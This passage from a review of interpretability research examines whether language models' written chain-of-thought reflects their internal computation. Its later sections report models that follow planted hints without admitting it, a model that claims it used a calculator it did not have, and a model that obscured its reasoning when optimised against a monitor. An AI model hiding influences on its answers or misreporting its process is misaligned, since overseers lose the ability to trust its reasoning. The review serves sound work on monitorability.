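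The team then used activation patching in Qwen2.5-7B to test which parts of the text affected the model's output. They kept the text fixed and replaced the activations for one equation, across four layers at a time, with activations from a problem with different numbers. Replacing activations in the written solution could change the final answer to that of the other problem, while replacing those in the question had little effect. To write the 5 in "B = 5", the model used the copy of "B = 2 + 3" it had just written, and patching the same equation in the question had almost no effect.

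This is strong evidence for these models and problems, but the setup encourages the models to rely on written steps. In the main experiments, every prompt included three demonstrations in the same format. On one type of problem, using 50 randomly generated demonstrations instead did not change when the values became readable. Each solution also copied out an equation before solving it, so the model had a copy nearby. The researchers also chose problems they expected to require written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 can work out a sum with three dependent steps without writing anything, so a much larger model might have the answer before it starts writing the solution.

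In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared two much smaller models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into features. For each GSM8K problem, they ran each model once with three worked solutions in the prompt and once with the problem alone, then copied features from the first run into the second. This made the right answer more likely in Pythia-2.8B, but in Pythia-70M it had no reliable benefit and often did harm.

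Researchers who copied internal features from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another concluded that written reasoning makes a model's internal computation more faithful if the model is large enough. Their experiment doesn't support such a strong claim. They patched only layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps of its own. The two prompts also differed in whether they contained demonstrations, so the copied features could reflect the format or the type of task, much as a function vector does. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often helped more than the ones that differed most between the two runs. The researchers suggest that useful information is spread over many features, but the result also makes it hard to connect the benefit to any particular reasoning step.

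### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the model can reach the answer without writing the steps. DeepSeek-R1 can recall the answers to many MMLU questions, so a probe finds them early. Kudo and colleagues' models apparently couldn't finish a two-step sum while reading it, so the answer appeared only as they wrote. Theoretical work suggests that no model of fixed depth can solve a long enough serial problem in one pass. Consistent with this, when Gurnee and colleagues damaged Sonnet 4.5's hidden working memory, its mathematics suffered less if it wrote out its steps.

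Difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the task. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, with smaller models trained on its output. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost from the start of the reasoning, while the probe for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. The trend isn't smooth, because the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights gave similar results. Still, the same question can require written computation in one model and only recall in another, which would explain why Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on the text.

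Average results also can't show whether a model uses both routes on every question or uses the text on some questions and ignores it on others. An altered step could change 40% of answers in either case. Resampling the same step many times on each question would help tell them apart. Changing the step should shift the answer probabilities on most questions if the model mixes both routes, but have a large effect on some questions and almost none on the rest if it switches between them.

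### Influences that the text leaves out

A written solution can also omit something that affected it, even if the model uses every step. Lindsey and colleagues traced an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku and, for comparison, two other pieces of written arithmetic.

In the first case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. In the second case, it had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't do directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. They couldn't rule out some computation that their method doesn't detect, such as a guess based on which cosines are common.

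In the third case, the prompt asked for the same cosine but added that a person had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards from that answer. Its next step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, and in the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for dividing by 5 led to 0.8, which the model gave as the cosine. Suppressing those features moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested a different final answer, the reasoning ended at that one instead. For the square root, the model kept finding the correct value whatever the person suggested.

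The backwards case shows that failing to mention an influence is different from failing to use a written step. The model may well have used the written 0.8 when it multiplied by 5. If so, changing the 0.8 would have changed the answer, and the solution would have passed a test of whether the steps matter, even though the text did not show where the 0.8 came from. A model could also state every influence on its answer and still produce that answer without using the steps. These three cases establish that the method can sometimes tell such computations apart, but the researchers chose artificial prompts and had a good idea of what they would find.

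Turpin and colleagues had shown the behavioural side of this in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added features to prompts that biased models towards particular answers, and the models wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the bias. Later studies usually plant a hint and calculate how often the text admits to using it. *CRoS* (2026) does this with questions that the model normally gets right and hints that point to a wrong answer:

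acknowledgement rate = (answers that switched to the hint and whose reasoning admits its influence) / (answers that switched to the hint)

If the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions and acknowledges using the hint in its reasoning on 10 of them, the rate is 25%. Questions where the answer didn't switch don't count, because they show no sign that the hint had any influence. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

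Yanda Chen and colleagues applied this kind of test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Jia and Mu report that the models acknowledged the influences on their answers in less than 20% of cases. According to Boppana and colleagues, reinforcement learning at first made the models more open about these influences, but the improvement stopped well short of full disclosure.

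Newer models still use hints without mentioning them, but how often they do so varies widely. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and several versions of Gemini 3. They put a wrong answer in a block of metadata next to GPQA questions that each model could usually answer. They measured how often the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

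A model that follows hints often doesn't necessarily conceal them often. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but mentioned them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 followed a moderate number and concealed the largest share. Written reasoning can make a model less susceptible to a hint. The final version of OLMo-3-32B, tested on different questions, chose the hinted answer 7 points more often than normal when it wrote out its reasoning, and 19 points more often when it had to answer immediately. Its steps evidently affected the answer, even though it failed to mention about half of the hints it followed.

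### Monitoring when the task requires written work

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that concealment should become harder when a model has to do the relevant computation in writing. To test this, they replaced the planted answer with a rule for calculating it. One rule in Dhoot and colleagues' replication is (X + D) mod 4, where letters stand for numbers starting with A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the result is 26 mod 4 = 2, which makes C the hinted answer.

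With these harder hints, the rate at which models followed hints without mentioning them fell close to normal for most of the eleven models. GPT-5.5 dropped from 38 points above the normal rate to 5 points above it. Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints but almost always showed the calculation. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points above normal, though its test used a different type of rule. These results support monitoring for behaviour that requires difficult computation, but the models may also have followed fewer hard hints because they couldn't decode them or because having to reason about the hints made them less inclined to use them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

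Models also differ in when they need to write out their reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues compared how well each model could decode a hint with and without written reasoning. When the hint was the remainder of a long multiplication, such as (381 × 350) mod 4, writing raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Opus may not have done the full multiplication, because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. Even if it used this shortcut, a monitor could not rely on the model needing to write, because the model would still have a way to do the task silently.

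The models usually showed their work even when they could have decoded the hint silently. The rate at which they followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made showing their work a habit. A habit is weaker protection than a limit on what the model can compute, and training could remove it. They cite earlier work in which optimising a model against a monitor led it to obscure its reasoning while it continued to behave badly. They conclude that developers have to test each model separately before relying on its written reasoning for safety. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

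## Separate modules or shared, distributed parts

If written reasoning had a separate module, developers could monitor that module directly, even when the text revealed little. A group of attention heads that chooses the next step in a deduction would count as a module if removing it stopped the model from choosing these steps in several subjects and formats, but left abilities such as translation mostly intact. Removing an equally important group of translation heads should impair translation but leave deduction mostly intact.

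### Heads for the steps of a deduction

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) looked for such heads in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-4. Each problem consists of facts and rules, with letters in place of real statements. Starting from A, F and K, the model might write that A and Rule 4 give D, then that F, K and Rule 2 give E. At each step, it has to choose a fact, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. Next-token predictions were least certain at these choices.

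The team wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one detail, such as the condition of a rule, so that the right choice changed. They ranked the heads by how far activation patching restored the probability of the right token. In Llama, one head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. For each kind of choice, the team selected the top five heads that fetched the relevant information and the top five that affected the choice (eight of each in Phi-4). These made up about 3% of a model's heads.

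With all heads intact, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the steps right and Llama about 50%. Zeroing the selected heads reduced all four models' accuracy to near zero, while zeroing 3% of heads at random reduced it much less. Zeroing the selected heads also lowered scores on two established logic tests. Phi-4 fell to 44.6% on the test with two possible answers and 29.2% on the test with three, both close to chance. The models still wrote in the right format, but their steps no longer made sense.

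These heads are clearly important to deduction, but they don't form a separate module. The team reused the same heads across datasets, but always with the same symbolic format. On MMLU, the general knowledge test, removing the heads for one kind of choice did about as much harm as removing three times as many random heads. Removing all the selected heads did substantially more harm than removing random ones, although the paper's introduction describes the loss as slight. The individual choices don't have separate circuits. Three heads in Llama fetch facts, rules and rule conditions, and in the Qwen models, different decisions also share heads.

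### Cognitive heads

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for specialised heads across a wider range of tasks. They used GPT-4o to break reasoning questions into 3,402 smaller ones, which human annotators checked. Each smaller question has one of eight labels, such as retrieving information from the text, recalling a fact, calculating or reasoning logically. They trained a probe to predict the label from the outputs of a model's attention heads, and called the heads that influenced the prediction most "cognitive heads". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 59 of the 1,024 heads qualified for calculation and 139 for inference.

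The removal tests are more informative than the probe. In six models, the team reduced the selected heads' outputs almost to zero and compared the effect with doing the same to an equal number of random heads. The table shows how many answers stayed similar to the model's original answers. A low score means the answers changed, but not necessarily that they became wrong.

| Suppressed heads | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
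|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | 83.8% | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Retrieval | 8.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Recall | 75.3% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 30.3% |

In Qwen, each group of heads mainly affects its own function, as we would expect from separate modules. In Llama, suppressing the retrieval heads changed slightly more recall answers than suppressing the recall heads did. Under another similarity measure, suppressing the recall heads had the larger effect, so the separation in Llama depends on the measure.

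Results for other functions were also uneven. In the same Llama model, 4.7% of logical-reasoning answers stayed similar when the logical-reasoning heads were suppressed, compared with 54.7% when random heads were. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 21.9% and 20.3%, so the selected heads mattered no more than random ones. Suppressing the calculation heads in Llama-3.2-3B had less effect than suppressing random heads. Pan and colleagues cite a finding that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or many simple detectors instead of one algorithm. If so, the calculation heads may be only part of what a model uses for arithmetic.

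On 100 school mathematics problems, suppressing the calculation heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 94% to 34%. In one solution, a model with these heads suppressed still explained how to eliminate a variable, but wrote that 27 × 4 = 100. This looks like damage to arithmetic in particular. However, this test compared the suppressed model with the intact model, not with a model that had random heads suppressed.

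Suppressing the heads for one function can also impair another function that uses different heads. When Ma and colleagues suppressed Llama's retrieval heads throughout a series of sub-questions, its score on the later calculations fell to zero. A separate calculation module would also fail without the right numbers, so a broad loss of ability doesn't by itself rule out modules. To test whether the two functions share heads or one just depends on the other's output, researchers could suppress the retrieval heads but give the model the correct numbers just before it calculates. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that one head may have several functions, which their method doesn't fully address.

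### Heads with overlapping functions

Some evidence for distributed processing comes from a small study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, August 2026). It tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short arithmetic word problems. In one run, the prompt contained a worked demonstration and the model wrote out its steps. In the other, the demonstration gave only an answer and the model answered directly.

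The researchers took each head's output at each token of the written solution and patched it into the direct run, just after "The answer is". No single head made a meaningful difference. They then grouped the tokens by part of speech, selected the three most influential heads for each group, and patched them together. This moved the model's predictions substantially towards those it made after writing the steps. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect in the same direction, so the heads must carry something besides the particular numbers. Random activations did not produce this improvement.

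A module can consist of many heads, so having to patch them together is not evidence against a module. The failures after the researchers zeroed the heads are more informative. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model then got right.

| Heads removed | Bare sums | Direct answers | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Selected with real activations | 3 | 4 | 0 |
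| Selected with random activations | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Selected at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The selected heads also mattered for bare sums such as 14 + 312, which involve neither demonstrations nor written steps. Without these heads, the model sometimes left out the phrase that introduces the answer, mixed in material from the demonstration, or garbled numbers. Dura and colleagues therefore describe a "reasoning-support" circuit with overlapping functions. They can't say which heads have which function, and results from such a small model may not hold for larger ones.

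### What random controls show

In all three studies, removing the selected heads usually did more harm than removing random ones, so the number of heads removed doesn't fully explain the harm. But most heads matter little to any one task, and removing heads that support many abilities would also do more harm than removing a random group.

Dura and colleagues' other control is stricter. They ranked heads by how the model responded when they patched in random activations, which tends to select heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. With these heads removed, the model solved only four problems when writing out its steps, compared with none when the heads selected with real activations were removed. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the heads' general sensitivity may explain much of the damage.

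The best control is to remove heads that matter to a different ability. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) did this in *Thinking Sparks!* with two reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on a larger model's output. They removed 5 to 10 heads at a time from either a circuit for mathematical reasoning or one for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, removing the reasoning heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 30% to 26.6%. Removing the trivia heads lowered the scores on all four mathematics and science tests to zero.

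In the seven-billion-parameter model, removing the reasoning heads raised the AIME score from 40% to 53.3%, and removing the trivia heads raised it to 50%. Some of these heads may have opposed correct answers, as some function-vector heads do, but a gain of four problems could also be noise. The selected heads did not behave like a reasoning module in either model. In the smaller model, heads chosen for trivia turned out to be essential for mathematics, which shows that a random control can be misleading.

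### When demonstrations contain written steps

A prompt with worked solutions involves both in-context learning and written reasoning. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-2 7B processes such prompts. They used invented categories so that the model couldn't rely on facts it had learned. For example, they might tell the model that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, then ask whether Max is bright.

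Dutta and colleagues divided each written solution into ten steps of three kinds: deciding what to write about next, copying a statement, and combining two statements into a new one. The heads they selected for combining statements could carry out all ten steps when the other heads' outputs were replaced with averages, and this required the fewest heads. They had expected a separate circuit for each kind of step, but the three groups shared many heads. They suggest that all these steps depend on linking related words and copying a match from earlier in the text, much as induction heads do.

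The model kept more than 90% of its accuracy with about 400 of its 1,024 heads. This is consistent with the 3% that Nguyen and colleagues found, because removing a few heads can break a computation that also needs hundreds of others. Nguyen and colleagues did not show that their 3% could perform deductions alone, and a circuit that needs 40% of a model's heads is hard to call separable.

Dutta and colleagues found parallel routes from the question and from the written steps. They also found attention heads that took the next word from the demonstrations, where the same invented word had a different role. While writing a step, the model paid extra attention to the corresponding step in the demonstrations. This suggests that the model continues to match against the prompt as it writes out its reasoning.

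Scratchpad reasoning and in-context learning probably share components, but these experiments can't measure how many. To find out, researchers would have to rank heads on demonstrations without written steps, rank them again on written steps without demonstrations, then remove each group and test both abilities. Some overlap would be unsurprising because some induction heads become function-vector heads during training, and iteration heads, like induction heads, find and retrieve earlier tokens.

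### How much is imitation of a format

In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025), Yang, Zhao and colleagues measured how closely six models followed their demonstrations. The models tended to take words for order and operations, such as "before" and "add", from the demonstrations, but took numbers from the question. The team then defined an answer template in which quantities and an operation give a new quantity, and a final sentence states the answer, as in "3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is 5".

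Yang and colleagues gave the models GSM8K problems with demonstrations from GSM8K or from other tests, including one about sports. Demonstrations that produced more matches to the template also produced higher accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across five models, though the lowest was not statistically significant. They conclude that written reasoning helps mainly by guiding the model towards a coherent structure, and that the logical correctness of individual steps matters less.

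The correlation is too weak a basis for that conclusion. A model that solves an arithmetic problem will usually write an equation and state the answer, so the template could just as easily be a result of success as a cause of it. Demonstrations from GSM8K can also show how to approach the problem, which examples about sports can't. The paper says its findings are suggestive and don't establish causes.

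Format alone also doesn't explain why, in Wei and colleagues' early experiments, written reasoning lost its benefit when it came after the answer. Nguyen and colleagues' damaged models kept the format but lost the reasoning, so different heads may support the two. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues varied the order in which the demonstrations explored the facts, and used patching to identify heads that carried this difference. Models can therefore pick up a search strategy from demonstrations as well as a layout. In chain-of-thought prompting, imitation probably accounts for much of how the steps look and some of how the model chooses them, but the model still has to work out the content of each step.

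### What training for reasoning adds

Reasoning models write long solutions even without demonstrations to imitate. Their training may build new circuits or teach the model to use existing ones. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine reasoning models with the base models they were trained from. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories of behaviour, such as checking a result, and trained a steering vector for each category in the base model.

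They then made a hybrid. The base model wrote the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add to the base model. On GSM8K, one base model with 32 billion weights scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, so the hybrid closed most of the gap:

(95.5 − 69.5) / (97.2 − 69.5) = 0.94

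Averaged over three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning. They closed only 11% for four models trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's solutions. In checks on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, choosing the categories at random closed 20–28% of the gap, and random vectors made the base model worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation also changes the behaviours themselves.

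The random controls are good evidence that the particular vectors matter. But the reasoning model still determined when to steer and which vector to use, and the team trained the vectors to predict that model's tokens, so the hybrid's score doesn't measure what the base model can do alone. The low figure for distillation might also mean that the method failed to find suitable vectors. The vectors don't qualify as modules either, because a vector can switch on a behaviour without showing which components carry it out or whether those components also do other things.

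Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a more limited kind of reuse in one distilled model. They ran its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on text in which the distilled model backtracked, often with the word "Wait". They averaged the base model's activations from shortly before each backtrack and subtracted its overall average activation. Adding this vector to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but adding it to the base model's did not. The vector didn't directly raise the logit of "wait", so the distilled model must have processed it further.

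In Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, steering this same base model closed almost none of the gap. The two results are consistent if the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, and distillation built at least part of the circuit in later layers that responds to it. Ward and colleagues caution that they studied only one reasoning model and that the direction was often active when the model didn't backtrack.

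Park and colleagues' circuit analysis supports the same conclusion. Distillation and fine-tuning on written solutions added many heads that the base model's circuits hadn't used, and most of these stayed in the circuits as fine-tuning continued. Reinforcement learning added fewer, and these came and went as the reward changed. All the added heads existed before the training and had only begun to contribute. The method compared typical openings of the base and trained models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", so some of the heads it selected may affect style rather than reasoning.

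In a model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned, removing about ten of the newly active attention heads often brought mathematics scores close to zero. Scores would also fall that low if the removal left the model unable to write coherent text, so calling these heads a reasoning module would require showing that the model kept its other abilities without them.
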